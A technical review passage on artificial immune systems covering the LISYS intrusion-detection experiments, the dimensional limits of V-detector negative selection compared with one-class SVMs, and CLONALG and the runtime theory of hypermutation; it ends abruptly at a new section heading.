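The 50-day record from the New Mexico network contained 2.3 million connections. Filtering reduced these to 1.5 million, which included 3,900 distinct strings. The researchers found seven real intrusions in the record and separated them from the normal traffic by hand. Most were probes for services with recently reported weaknesses. In one intrusion, intruders had taken over an internal computer and used it to probe about 4,500 outside machines.

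Hofmeyr and Forrest had a working prototype, but they reported results from a simulation of all 50 nodes on one machine, which could run through months of traffic in hours. For normal traffic, the simulation drew connections at random from the recorded data, in proportion to how often each had occurred, and counted 25,000 of them as a day. Every run started with only immature detectors and went through 30 days of normal traffic. The seven intrusions followed one at a time, each with its original timing, with a day of normal traffic between them.

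Over 30 runs, LISYS averaged 1.76 false positives a day during the last 20 of the 30 normal days. Specialists at the time regarded fewer than ten a day as very low. LISYS detected all seven intrusions and caught at least 44% of the hostile connections in each. The 100 detectors on each computer, each a string of 49 bits, took up only about 600 bytes.

### What each mechanism contributed

False positives rose from 1.7 a day to 15 when the researchers cut the tolerization period from four days to half a day, probably because a shorter period is more likely to miss normal connections. In randomly drawn traffic, a normal connection that occurs *k* times a day on average stays absent for *T* days with probability e⁻ᵏᵀ, so one that occurs twice a day has a 37% chance of not appearing in half a day but only a 0.03% chance of not appearing in four days. Connections of roughly this frequency are the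 most likely source of false alarms, because rarer ones seldom accumulate ten matches before the count decays. However, a longer period leaves more detectors idle at any time and makes an infrequent attack more likely to destroy the detectors that would have caught it.

The activation threshold reduced false positives almost in proportion to its size. Hofmeyr measured 70.3 false positives a day with a threshold of one and 7.8 with a threshold of ten on the last week of real traffic, kept in its original order and tested without costimulation. The average share of hostile connections caught across the seven intrusions fell much less, from 100% to 81%, because those connections came in bursts.

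Hofmeyr and Forrest report that costimulation cut false positives by a factor of three, but the thesis shows that the reduction depends on how quickly the operator responds. With a threshold of ten, the rate fell from 7.8 a day to 2.6 when the program deleted unconfirmed detectors after about six minutes. With the one-day delay that LISYS used in the main test, the rate fell only to 4.3, because a faulty detector could keep raising alarms until the delay ended. To get the full reduction, an operator must confirm every genuine alarm within about six minutes. The experiments also assumed that the operator never made a mistake.

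To test memory, the researchers gave LISYS 1,000 random connections between internal machines, which resemble normal traffic and are hard to detect. It caught 25% of them. Twenty days later it caught 75% of the same connections, with memory detectors limited to a tenth of the total. Without detector turnover, the second result was no better than the first. Turnover supplies detectors for connections that earlier ones missed, and memory keeps the detectors that have already worked.

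The evidence for the other two mechanisms is weaker. Sensitivity levels improved detection up to tenfold in a simulated attack from many addresses, but Hofmeyr found no effect on the seven real intrusions. Hofmeyr and Forrest credited different representations with up to a threefold improvement in detecting hostile connections that resemble normal ones. In the thesis, substring hashing improved detection of such connections by a factor of only 1.6. Another kind of hashing produced a threefold gain but made detectors harder to generate. Substring hashing made no difference for strings far from self.

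Hofmeyr also tested how the system responds when normal traffic suddenly changes. He trained the detectors on one week's traffic, with 869 distinct connections, and then exposed them to traffic drawn from all 3,900. False positives began at more than 1,000 a day and fell below 100 within a week, as the most common new connections eliminated the detectors that matched them. The decline then slowed, and with one day of tolerization and no decay of match counts, the system still raised 39 a day after twelve weeks.

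### Limits of the original test

The filtering made the task easier by removing legitimate traffic that would have kept producing new strings. Besides the traffic to web and file-transfer servers, the researchers removed connections from computers whose addresses changed each time they dialled in, and excluded one machine that an administrator used to scan the network at irregular intervals. The figure of 1.76 false positives a day therefore applies to the more predictable part of the network's traffic, and the system would have missed an attack on one of the filtered services.

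The design also depended on broadcast networks, where every node receives the same traffic. Switched networks, which were already replacing them, send each computer only its own packets. LISYS looked only at the start of TCP connections, so it could not detect attacks that used other protocols.

Activation thresholds can also let attacks go undetected, as Hofmeyr and Forrest acknowledged. An attacker can stay below the threshold by making fewer than ten connections, or by spreading them out so that the count decays between them. The test could not measure how much this matters, because each of the seven intrusions contained at least 36 hostile connections.

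The simulated traffic is probably the most serious limitation. The activation threshold works well if attacks come in bursts and unfamiliar normal connections do not. The simulation drew each normal connection independently, which removed any bursts from the normal traffic and so guaranteed the second condition. In the real traffic, unfamiliar normal connections may have come in bursts. In the thesis, the last week of traffic in its original order produced 4.3 false positives a day with the same threshold and costimulation delay, but without decay, which would have lowered the figure.

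### A simplified version on six computers

In *Revisiting LISYS*, Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman, members of the same group, later tested a simplified version of LISYS on new data. This version had tolerization, activation thresholds and detector turnover but no costimulation, memory, sensitivity levels or permutations. They recorded 22,329 packets over two weeks in November 2001 from six computers behind a firewall. To avoid discarding web traffic, they treated it as if it had all passed through one intermediary machine, which removes most of the variety in outside addresses.

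They trained the system on the first 15,000 packets, which contained only 131 distinct strings. A test set of later normal traffic and attacks contained 551 distinct strings. With *r* = 12, a large detector set matched about 90% of the strings that any valid detector could have matched, and the first 1,000 to 2,000 detectors provided most of this coverage. Some of the matched strings were harmless, so this figure measures coverage, not accuracy. A threshold of ten again gave the fewest false positives. Longer tolerization also reduced false positives, but roughly linearly, whereas the original experiments had found an exponential relationship. The researchers had no theoretical explanation for the linear relationship, and they did not fully understand why *r* = 10 worked better than *r* = 12.

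They produced most of the attacks with a security scanner called Nessus, and the results were mixed. In one group of five attacks, only two stood out clearly from normal traffic: a denial-of-service attack, which floods a machine with requests, and an attack on a file server. When a stealthy port scan preceded a noisy one, the system detected nothing unusual in the first half of the data. It easily detected a full port scan. Balthrop and colleagues cited an informal survey suggesting that even a perfect detector that examined only connection-opening packets would catch at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack.

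### The full system against a simpler rival

In *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) tested the complete design on 62 days of traffic from a network with 17 active machines. They kept the normal traffic in its original order, and noted that normal packets that trigger false alarms can also come in bursts. They left in connections to file-transfer servers and machines with changing addresses, and handled web traffic as the earlier study had. From day 40 they inserted five attacks, spaced a day apart. They ran the simulation 120 times with 50 nodes of 100 detectors each.

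Apart from adjusting for traffic volume, they changed only two settings, raising the activation threshold from 10 to 100 and the tolerization period from four days to 20. They called the changes minimal because there were only two, but both were large. With 20 days of tolerization and an average mature life of 14 days, the earlier formula puts the long-run share of immature detectors at 20/34, or 59%. They also acknowledged choosing the settings with the help of data that included the attacks, which makes the results a less reliable guide to performance on a new network.

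| | Hofmeyr and Forrest | Balthrop and colleagues | Glickman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers on the network | 50 | 6 | 17 |
| Length of the record | 50 days | 2 weeks | 62 days |
| Packets per day | 25,000 | 1,600 | 6,700 |
| Normal traffic | Randomly redrawn | Original order | Original order |
| Tolerization in attack tests | 4 days | 15,000 packets, about 9 days | 20 days |
| Activation threshold | 10 | 10 | 100 |
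| False positives per day | 1.76 | No daily rate | 4.1 |
| Attacks detected | 7 of 7 | Mixed | 4 of 5 in most runs |

The system raised 4.1 false positives a day and flagged 61.4% of the attack packets. Its false positive rate, relative to the amount of traffic, was about nine times that of the original test, although the two versions counted alarms slightly differently. The 61.4% mostly reflects two attacks, the denial-of-service attack and the one on the file server, which together supplied 90% of the attack packets.

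LISYS flagged at least one packet of the denial-of-service attack in 119 of the 120 runs, of the file-server attack in 109, of a search for little-used services in 99 and of a probe for remote-login services in 83. It detected an attack on the firewall in only one run, because that attack had 12 packets, too few to raise a count from zero to 100. The search for little-used services had only 27 packets, so its detection must have depended on lowered thresholds or on matches left over from earlier attacks. These five attacks were chosen from a set of eight, and seven of the eight came from the same laptop, which would have made leftover matches more likely.

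Glickman and colleagues compared LISYS with a very simple program, packet hash, to find out whether the complexity of LISYS was worthwhile. Packet hash stored every distinct packet from the first 30 days, 860 in all, and then reported any packet that was not on the list. It caught 97.7% of the attack packets but raised 101.7 false positives a day. The researchers then added features of LISYS to it. An activation threshold reduced false positives, but by the time these fell below ten a day, the program was missing far more attack packets than LISYS. Costimulation worked better, because the program could add each false alarm to its list of normal packets.

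Costimulation combined with approximate matching cut packet hash's false positives to about 20 a day, and the program still caught 80% to 98% of the attack packets. An operator who can handle 20 false alarms a day would do better with packet hash than with LISYS, which is better only when the limit is below about ten. Packet hash was also more consistent. LISYS's false positives per day varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.87, almost as large as the average, because each run used different random detectors and hash tables.

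The authors also removed parts of LISYS to test what each contributed. Disabling memory detectors made no significant difference. They attributed this to the attacks coming only a day apart, which left ordinary detectors still at or near their thresholds when the next attack began. Memory might have helped if the attacks had been further apart, as they were in the original test. Giving every node the same representation did not significantly change the average results either, but it raised the standard deviation of false positives to 5.34 a day.

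One test of turnover froze the detector set after 30 days of tolerization and also gave every node the same representation. The frozen system caught fewer attack packets than standard LISYS and did not raise noticeably more false alarms. The longer tolerization would itself have reduced false alarms, so a second test ran full LISYS with the same 30 days. It raised fewer false alarms than the frozen version.

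The frozen system performed only slightly better than the most elaborate version of packet hash. The main remaining difference was that LISYS stored patterns of nonself and packet hash stored patterns of self. Glickman and colleagues suggested that the small advantage came from the match counts. In LISYS each detector had its own count, so ten similar packets were more likely to raise an alarm than ten unrelated ones, whereas packet hash added all unfamiliar packets to one total. They did not know whether separate counts would help on other networks.

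## Detectors for numerical data and their limits in many dimensions

LISYS and packet hash compared strings of labels, such as services, which are either the same or different. Many other systems produce measurements, such as temperatures, connection times or bytes sent. A program can write a measurement in bits, but string matching then ignores how far apart two values are. In eight bits, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so these neighbours differ in every position, while 0 and 128 agree in seven positions in a row. Dividing each measurement into ranges, as Kim and Bentley did, helps only a little, because a string rule treats adjacent ranges as no more alike than distant ones.

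In 2002 and 2003 González, Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a form of negative selection that works directly on numbers. The program scales each measurement to run from 0 to 1, so a record of *n* measurements becomes a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. A detector is a sphere that matches every point inside it. Each normal example also has a small sphere around it, because values close to a normal example are probably normal too. The radius of this small sphere is called the self radius.

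### Detectors of different sizes

In the early versions, all detectors had the same radius. Large detectors cannot fit into narrow spaces between normal examples, and it takes many small ones to cover wide empty areas. *Augmented Negative Selection Algorithm with Variable-Coverage Detectors* (Ji and Dasgupta, 2004) introduced a method called V-detector, which makes each detector as large as its position allows.

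The program picks a random point in the cube. If the point lies inside an existing detector, the program adds one to a counter and picks another point. If not, it measures the distance *d* from the point to the nearest self example and subtracts the self radius *r*ₛ:

*r* = *d* − *r*ₛ

If *r* is greater than *r*ₛ, the point becomes the centre of a new detector with radius *r*. Otherwise the program discards the point. Either way, the counter goes back to zero.

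An example in two dimensions has three self points, (0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4), with a self radius of 0.1. The first random point, (0.7, 0.8), is 0.71, 0.72 and 0.5 from the self points, so it becomes a detector with radius 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The next point, (0.9, 0.6), lies inside this detector, 0.28 from its centre, so the counter rises to one. The point (0.8, 0.1) lies outside the first detector and its nearest self point is 0.5 away, so it becomes a second detector, also with radius 0.4. The point (0.3, 0.3) is 0.1 from two self points, so its radius would be zero and the program discards it.

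With these two detectors, the program reports the item (0.6, 0.5), which is 0.32 from the first centre, and accepts (0.3, 0.25), which is outside both. It also accepts (0.1, 0.9), although the nearest self point is 0.58 away, because no detector covers that corner yet. A later random point at (0.1, 0.9) would produce a detector with radius 0.48.

Detectors cannot cover some gaps between self points, which leaves holes like those among strings. If two self points are 0.3 apart, the point halfway between them is 0.15 from each and therefore outside both self spheres. A detector centred there would have a radius of 0.05, which is too small, and no valid detector centred elsewhere reaches it.

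The counter determines when the program stops. If *m* random points in a row land inside detectors, the program estimates that the detectors cover at least 1 − 1/*m* of the space. A coverage target of 99% therefore requires 100 such points in a row, and a target of 80% requires five.

This rule is crude. In *A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005) ran V-detector twice on the same nine self points with a target of 80%. It stopped once after 26 detectors and once after 11. A high target gives steadier results but can take very long to reach, since points that land among the self examples also reset the counter. If self fills 5% of the space, a run of 100 points without a reset takes about 3,400 random points on average, and a run of 10,000, for a target of 99.99%, will practically never occur. The program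 then stops only when it reaches one of its other limits. One of these was meant to end the search after too many failed candidates, but Stibor and colleagues noticed that it could never take effect because the published listing reset that count each time as well.

### Results in two and four dimensions

Ji and Dasgupta first tried V-detector on normal regions shaped like a cross and a ring, with 100 training points each. A larger self radius lowered both the detection rate and the number of false positives. Raising the target coverage from 99% to 99.99% made no significant difference to detection but required many more detectors and produced more false positives. They also described a "boundary dilemma", in which the self sphere of a training point near the edge of the normal region extends into nonself and hides anomalies there. The program usually cannot identify these points.

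They then used Fisher's iris data, which give four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species, 50 of each. One species served as normal and the other two as anomalies. For comparison they took published results from an earlier numerical method with 1,000 detectors of fixed size, which looked at two adjacent measurements at a time. These are the results after training on half of the normal flowers:

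| Normal species | Fixed-size: detected | Fixed-size: false positives | V-detector: detected | V-detector: false positives | V-detector: average number of detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 100% | 11.2% | 99.97% | 1.3% | 16 |
| Versicolor | 96.0% | 22.2% | 88.3% | 8.4% | 110 |
| Virginica | 97.2% | 33.3% | 93.6% | 13.2% | 108 |

V-detector raised far fewer false positives but missed more anomalies, so the table does not show that it was clearly better for the two harder species. It used many fewer detectors, but 110 is still more than four times the 25 flowers in the training set, and comparing each new flower directly with those 25 would have taken less work.

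### What happens to a sphere

The difficulty with spheres in many dimensions is geometrical. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems*, started from the formula for the volume of a sphere of radius *r* in *n* dimensions:

*V* = π^(*n*/2) · *r*ⁿ / Γ(*n*/2 + 1)

For even *n*, Γ(*n*/2 + 1) is the factorial of *n*/2. The largest sphere that fits inside the unit cube has a radius of 0.5, so in ten dimensions its volume is π⁵/120 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0025. The sphere touches the middle of every face in any number of dimensions, but the corners get farther from it as the number of dimensions grows.

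| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the sphere | Distance from centre to corner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 52.4% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 16.4% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 2.24 |
| 41 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰% | 3.20 |

Detectors of a fixed, modest size are therefore impractical in many dimensions. With a radius of 0.1, even if they never overlapped, it would take 32 detectors to match the area of the unit square and about 3.9 billion to match the volume of the ten-dimensional cube. V-detector needs fewer detectors because it uses larger spheres, but a sphere large enough to cover a useful share of the cube extends far outside it. Stibor and colleagues gave the example of a sphere with radius 3 in 41 dimensions, whose volume is 51 billion times that of the cube. A sphere's volume also becomes more concentrated near its surface as the number of dimensions grows. In 50 dimensions,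 99.5% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius, compared with 19% in two dimensions.

### The comparison with a one-class support vector machine

*Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* (Stibor, Mohr and colleagues, 2005) found that negative selection on numerical data needed examples of anomalies as well as normal data to reach high accuracy, although its supporters had presented learning from normal data alone as one of its strengths. It probably needs examples of anomalies because the self radius is hard to choose without them.

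Their main rival method was the one-class support vector machine, which learns from normal examples only. It measures how similar two records are with a function called a kernel, commonly *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²), which equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant γ. Using a kernel amounts to placing the records in a space with many more dimensions, where the method looks for the plane farthest from the origin that keeps nearly all the training examples on its far side. A setting called ν limits the fraction allowed on the near side.

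The result is a simple test. A new record *x* counts as normal if

Σ αᵢ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) > ρ

where the *x*ᵢ are training examples, and the training determines their weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ. Most of the weights are zero, so the program needs to keep only the remaining examples, the support vectors. In effect it asks whether the new record is similar enough to a selected few of the old ones. It never has to fill the space where normal data do not occur.

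In the *Comparative Study*, Stibor and colleagues tested both methods on the KDD Cup 1999 data, a public collection of network connections with 41 fields each. They drew 20 random samples, each with 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks, trained on the normal connections and tested on the whole sample. They ran V-detector 20 times on each sample. They also tested positive selection, which accepts a record if it lies within the self radius of any training example, and the Parzen window, which uses the training examples to estimate the density of normal data at each point and reports records where that density is low.

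| Method | Attacks detected | False positives | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-detector, self radius 0.1 | 0.65% | 0% | 1.6 detectors on average |
| V-detector, best self radius tried | 2.66% | 0% | 1.4 detectors on average |
| Positive selection | 99.99% to 100% | 0% | 9,727 examples |
| Parzen window | 99.93% | 0% | 9,727 examples |
| One-class support vector machine, ν = 0.01 | 99.82% | 0.99% | 103 support vectors |

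The false positive figures are not very informative because the methods were tested on the same normal connections they had trained on, a practice that Stibor and colleagues later wrote should be avoided. Positive selection scored 100% even with a self radius of 0.000005, at which it does little more than look for exact copies of the training connections. The detection rates also provide very little evidence about quieter intrusions, because about 99% of the attacks were denial-of-service floods. Neither weakness in the test accounts for the poor performance of V-detector, which missed at least 97% of the same floods that every other method caught.

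Stibor and colleagues argued that the program stopped after one or two detectors because its estimate of coverage was too imprecise to reveal that a huge sphere covers only some of the cube's corners. This explanation does not fit their own settings well. With a target of 99% coverage, the program stops only after 100 random points in a row have landed inside its detectors. If the detectors missed even a tenth of the cube, that would happen about once in 38,000 attempts.

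More likely, a single detector did cover nearly the whole cube. Two random points in a 41-dimensional unit cube are typically about 2.6 apart, while a random point is about 3.7 from any given corner. After scaling, most fields of an ordinary KDD record are close to 0 or 1, so the record lies near a corner. The first random point therefore produces a detector with a radius of about 3.7, and almost every later point falls inside it. The attacks fall outside it because an attack that differs from normal traffic in only a few of its 41 fields probably lies in the same small part of the cube that the detector has to avoid. If so, the coverage estimate was roughly correct but useless, because real anomalies are not spread evenly through the cube.

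### The replies

Ji and Dasgupta (2006) answered in *Applicability issues of the real-valued negative selection algorithms* that many of the reported problems came from "improper usage" or also affect other methods. They argued that negative selection is flexible, for example in its choice of distance measure, that no method suits every data set, and that much depends on how the data are represented.

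The point about representation is partly valid. For the KDD test, Stibor and colleagues had replaced symbols with arbitrary numbers, such as 0, 1 and 2 for three protocols, which makes the first protocol seem closer to the second than to the third. But the other methods performed adequately on the same numbers. The claim of improper usage is harder to support, because Stibor and colleagues used the coverage target and limits that Ji and Dasgupta had recommended, then searched for the self radius that gave the best results.

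A second reply was to improve the estimate of coverage. *Estimating the detector coverage in a negative selection algorithm* (2005) introduced a statistical measure with a stated level of confidence. Ji and Dasgupta (2009), in *V-detector*, built such a measure into the generation of detectors, so that the program reaches its target coverage with a given probability. This corrects a real defect, since by the worst-case bound that Stibor and colleagues used, an estimate from five random points can be off by about 65 percentage points at 90% confidence, whereas 1,000 points reduce the error to 5. The 2009 version could also treat the training data as a whole instead of point by point, to find the boundary of self more exactly. However, even when coverage is estimated to three decimal places, the detectors can still miss attacks that occupy only a tiny fraction of the cube.

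Reducing the number of dimensions addresses the cause more directly. The designer can pick out the few important fields, combine several into one, or compare two or three at a time, as the fixed-size method did with the iris data. Many of the variants that Gupta and Dasgupta list from 2012 to 2020 take a similar approach, selecting fields or grouping the data before generating detectors. However, the program may miss an anomaly that shows up only in an omitted field or in an unusual combination of fields that it never compares. Choosing the fields well also requires some idea of what the anomalies will look like. Stibor and colleagues mentioned another remedy, a different measure of distance for data with many dimensions, but did not test it on V-detector.

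### Handwritten digits

Stibor and Timmis continued the dispute with a harder test in *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection vs. Real-Valued Positive Selection and One-Class SVM*. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, each with 28 × 28 pixels and so 784 dimensions. They trained each method on images of one digit and counted the other nine digits as anomalies. This time they kept the test images separate from the training images, and they used only a tenth of each set to save time.

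V-detector produced no results because it never finished. Stibor and Timmis used Ji's software with the newer estimate of coverage, tried three coverage targets and six self radii from 0.1 to 7.5, and finally cut the training set to 60 images of the digit 9. They concluded that the method "is not a realistic approach for real-world anomaly detection problems" because spheres cannot efficiently fill such a cube without covering self. That explanation is plausible for the largest radii. For the smaller ones, the arithmetic that accounts for the KDD result predicts that V-detector would again create one enormous detector and stop early. Part of the failure may therefore be due to the software.

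The one-class support vector machine detected 60% of the anomalies with 3.5% false positives at its strictest setting, and 80% with 15% at its loosest. Positive selection did better, detecting 88% with 15.6% false positives and 83% with 10.1%. The radii that produced these scores all lie between 6.2 and 6.6, a narrow range that would have been hard to find using only normal images. Positive selection took about two hours to process one digit at one radius, while the support vector machine processed all ten digits at every setting in under five minutes. Stibor and Timmis made only modest claims for the method, noting that it is a nearest-neighbour classifier with a distance limit and that classifying with spheres was an idea more than forty years old.

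Ji and Dasgupta argued that positive selection is unrealistic when there are more self examples than detectors, because the program has to compare each new item with every self example. Stibor and Timmis replied that the designer can shrink the training set by grouping similar examples and replacing each group with its average. On the digits, this reduced false positives but also slightly lowered the detection rate.

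### Whether an advantage remains

Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin (2008) wrote in *The DCA* that this criticism had to some extent discredited the use of artificial immune systems in security, and they looked to other parts of immunology for a replacement. Work on negative selection continued, mostly on further variants. These positioned detectors with genetic algorithms, reduced their overlap or clustered the self examples first, and their developers often compared them with V-detector and older versions. Stibor and Timmis had already complained in 2007 that researchers compared one version of negative selection with the next instead of looking for theoretical results. Some variants, such as the Outlier Robust Negative Selection Algorithm, need examples of nonself for training, which removes the main reason for using the method.

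Gupta and Dasgupta compared negative selection with about twenty other kinds of detector, including isolation forests and autoencoders. Isolation forests split the data at random and report the items that take the fewest splits to separate from the rest. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal data, and so reconstruct unfamiliar data badly. Gupta and Dasgupta report that negative selection gave better results than most other methods on nonlinear data and took less computation time than neural networks. They also state that negative selection can handle data with many dimensions, while the one-class support vector machine fails on nonlinear data. These claims are hard to reconcile with the KDD and MNIST results. They also overlook the kernel, which lets the support vector machine draw curved boundaries. Dasgupta helped to invent V-detector, which is another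 reason to want independent confirmation.

The rival methods have a structural advantage because they model the given examples, which Stibor and colleagues wrote makes more sense than modelling the space around them. The examples show where normal data lie, but not where in the much larger remaining space an anomaly will appear. For data with more than a handful of fields, the controlled comparisons give no reason to choose spherical detectors over a one-class support vector machine, or even over a nearest-neighbour test. With two to four fields, both V-detector and the simpler methods work.

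Negative selection still has one advantage unrelated to accuracy, which is that its detectors can be divided among small devices that work independently. A match with a single detector is enough to report an item, so a device that holds a tenth of the detectors can raise valid alarms by itself, although it misses more anomalies, whereas a device that holds a tenth of the normal examples would report many ordinary items as anomalies. This advantage matters only where memory is scarce and the devices cannot consult one another, and the 103 support vectors that were enough for the KDD data would fit on almost any device.

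## Clonal selection and immune networks

The detectors described so far do not improve, because each keeps its randomly generated pattern until the program deletes the detector. Even LISYS, which promotes successful detectors to memory detectors, does not change their patterns. By contrast, the B cells that bind an antigen best multiply, and their copies mutate. Algorithms that imitate this process need a score for every candidate, so researchers have used them mainly for optimisation and classification, where such a score is available.

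### CLONALG step by step

The best known of these algorithms is CLONALG, from *Learning and Optimization Using the Clonal Selection Principle*, by de Castro and Von Zuben (2002). It keeps a population of *N* strings, called antibodies. To learn a given pattern, it repeats six steps:

1. Score every antibody by its affinity for the pattern.
2. Select the *n* antibodies with the highest affinity.
3. Clone them, making more copies of those that rank higher.
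4. Mutate the copies, changing those with high affinity less.
5. Score the mutated copies, and let the best one replace the stored memory antibody for this pattern if its affinity is higher.
6. Replace the *d* worst of the other antibodies with random new ones.

The antibody ranked *i* receives

round(β*N*/*i*)

clones, where β is a clone factor that the designer chooses. With *N* = 10 and β = 1, the top three antibodies receive 10, 5 and 3 clones. Only rank counts here, so an antibody with an affinity of 0.91 gets twice as many clones as a runner-up with 0.90.

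The mutation rate depends on the affinity itself:

α = e^(−ρ*f*)

Here *f* is the affinity, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the decay constant ρ sets how quickly the rate falls. If α is the chance that each bit flips, a decay constant of 5 has these effects on strings of 22 bits, the length used in some of the paper's tests:

| Affinity | Mutation rate | Average number of bits changed |
|---|---|---|
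| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 22 |

About 86% of the copies of a perfect antibody stay unchanged, compared with 15% for an antibody with an affinity of 0.5.

In an optimisation problem, the affinity of an antibody is the value of the function at the point the antibody represents, since there is no pattern to match. If the user wants several good solutions instead of one, the program selects every antibody and gives each the same number of clones. An antibody on a low peak then has as many chances to improve as one on a high peak, and affinity affects only the mutation rate.

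In the first test, CLONALG learned eight characters, each a picture of 120 black or white dots. It had ten antibodies, eight of them reserved as memory, and converged after 250 generations. The test showed that the mechanism works but not that it is useful, since a program that already has the eight pictures could simply store them. In a second test, CLONALG found the shortest tour of 30 cities in 300 generations. With de Castro and Von Zuben's settings, the cloning formula gives about 3,350 copies per generation, or about a million candidate tours in all.

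The sixth step mattered when the population lacked variety. The researchers tested CLONALG on a function with five peaks, starting with ten identical antibodies. It found all five peaks when random strings replaced a fifth of the population in each generation, but only three when none were replaced. They recommended replacing 5% to 20%, because higher rates turn the procedure into a random search.

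### The comparison with genetic algorithms

Like CLONALG, a genetic algorithm scores, selects, copies and mutates a population of strings. The main difference is that genetic algorithms usually also use crossover, which joins part of one solution to part of another. CLONALG relies on mutation instead, at a rate that is often much higher and varies between antibodies. Greensmith and colleagues wrote that clonal selection algorithms strongly resemble genetic algorithms without crossover. De Castro and Von Zuben themselves called CLONALG "evolutionary-like" and acknowledged that evolution strategies, an older family of algorithms, already adjusted their own mutation rates.

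The researchers compared CLONALG with a genetic algorithm that used fitness sharing, a method that lowers the scores of solutions that crowd together. On a function with unevenly spaced peaks, the genetic algorithm concentrated on the highest peaks and missed others, while CLONALG found more peaks, including the highest. The evidence is plots of typical runs, and the researchers said they had chosen the genetic algorithm's settings ad hoc.

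*Comparison Study for Clonal Selection Algorithm and Genetic Algorithm* (2012), another small experiment, gave the opposite impression. Clonal selection was faster on the sphere function, which has a single smooth minimum, but the genetic algorithm did much better on Rastrigin's function, which has many local minima. Such results depend heavily on both programs' settings, so they cannot establish which method is better in general.

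### What runtime analysis proves

Runtime analysis avoids this difficulty with proofs of how the number of candidates an algorithm must evaluate grows with the string length, *n*. The simplest test function, OneMax, counts the 1s in a string, so the best string is all 1s. A program that flips one random bit at a time and keeps any improvement needs about *n* log *n* evaluations to find it.

CLONALG's mutation rule does far worse. *On Inversely Proportional Hypermutations with Mutation Potential* (Corus, Oliveto and Yazdani, 2019) cites a proof by Zarges that an algorithm with this rule almost certainly needs exponential time on OneMax if it measures affinity against the known optimum. One cause is that when a string has only one wrong bit left, a copy succeeds only if that bit flips and no other does. With ρ = 5, the chance of this is about one in 285 for 100 bits, one in 131,000 for 1,000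 bits and one in 113 million for 2,000 bits.

The designer can raise ρ to the natural logarithm of *n*, which reduces the mutation rate at the optimum to 1/*n*. Zarges showed that this does not help enough. A random starting string has about half of its bits right, so the rule still changes about √*n* bits in each copy. Once a string has clearly more right bits than wrong ones, that many random changes usually make it worse. The proof does not directly cover programs that instead scale affinity by the best solution found so far, which gives that solution the lowest mutation rate from the start.

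Opt-IA, another clonal selection algorithm, uses even higher mutation rates, flipping up to a fixed fraction of the bits. *When Hypermutations and Ageing Enable Artificial Immune Systems to Outperform Evolutionary Algorithms*, by Corus, Oliveto and Yazdani (2018), proves that this works only if the program flips the bits one at a time, checks the score after each flip and stops at the first improvement. Without that rule, the program needs exponential time on any function with a reasonably small number of optima. For example, if it always flips exactly 50 of 100 bits, it produces one of about 10²⁹ equally likely strings.

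With the stopping rule, high mutation rates help on some functions and hurt on others. The table leaves out constant factors and population size.

| Test function | Standard mutation | Immune operators |
|---|---|---|
| OneMax: count the 1s | *n* log *n* | *n*² log *n* (hypermutation) |
| LeadingOnes: count the 1s before the first 0 | *n*² | *n*³ (hypermutation) |
| Jump: cross a gap of *k* bits to reach the optimum | *n*ᵏ | at most *n*ᵏ⁺¹(e/*k*)ᵏ (hypermutation) |
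| Cliff: accept a drop, then climb again | exponential if the cliff is far from the optimum | *n* log *n* (ageing) |
| HyperTrap: follow a narrow path past a trap | little more than *n*³ | exponential (hypermutation and ageing) |

Hypermutation is slow on the first two functions because, near the optimum, most bits are already correct. The first flip is usually a mistake, and the program may then evaluate a long series of worse strings before it stops. But continuing through worse strings can also get it across a gap. With *n* = 100 and a gap of six bits, standard mutation needs about 2.6 trillion evaluations on average to flip exactly the right bits, whereas hypermutation needs at most about 120 billion, less than a twentieth as many.

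Ageing removes solutions that have gone too long without improving. On the Cliff function, the whole population gathers at the edge of the cliff and grows old there. Occasionally one solution produces a worse copy beyond the edge in the same generation that the others die. No better solutions remain to displace the surviving copy, so it can climb the second slope to the optimum. This works best with a small population and a cliff far from the optimum.

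Corus and colleagues also constructed a function, HiddenPath, on which Opt-IA needs both mechanisms to be efficient. Like HyperTrap, it was designed for a proof, and neither function shows how often practical problems have similar structures. *Artificial Immune Systems Can Find Arbitrarily Good Approximations* (2018) provides some evidence from a more natural problem, number partitioning, in which a list of numbers must be divided into two groups with sums as equal as possible. Finding the best division is computationally hard, but immune algorithms can come as close to it as the user wishes.

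The theory has also cast doubt on an earlier experiment. Opt-IA's developers had reported that it never found the optimum of a simple trap function on strings longer than 50 bits. Corus and colleagues proved that it should need only on the order of *μn*² log *n* evaluations, where *μ* is the population size and *n* is the string length. They suspected that the original program had omitted the stopping rule or that its limit of 500,000 evaluations was too low. The limit is a plausible explanation for longer strings, since the expression comes to about 460,000 for a population of ten 100-bit strings.

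Jansen and Zarges showed that Opt-IA's original rule for reducing mutation as solutions improve never takes the number of flips below half its maximum on OneMax, so it barely works as intended. They also studied contiguous hypermutation, which changes bits only within one randomly chosen stretch of the string. According to *Fast Artificial Immune Systems* (2018), they proved that it needs at most about *n*² log *n* evaluations on a function where standard mutation needs exponential time.

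A better rule for lowering the mutation rate helps, but the best one requires knowing where the optimum is. In 2019, Corus and colleagues made the number of flips shrink exponentially as the search neared the optimum, which cut the time on OneMax from *n*² log *n* to little more than *n*^1.5. In practice, a program can measure distance only to the best solution it has found. If a better solution lies in another direction, the mutation rate rises as the search approaches it, and on a function with two peaks this cancelled the gain. They restored the gain by making the rate fall equally in every direction from the best solution found so far.

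### Learning to detect and classify

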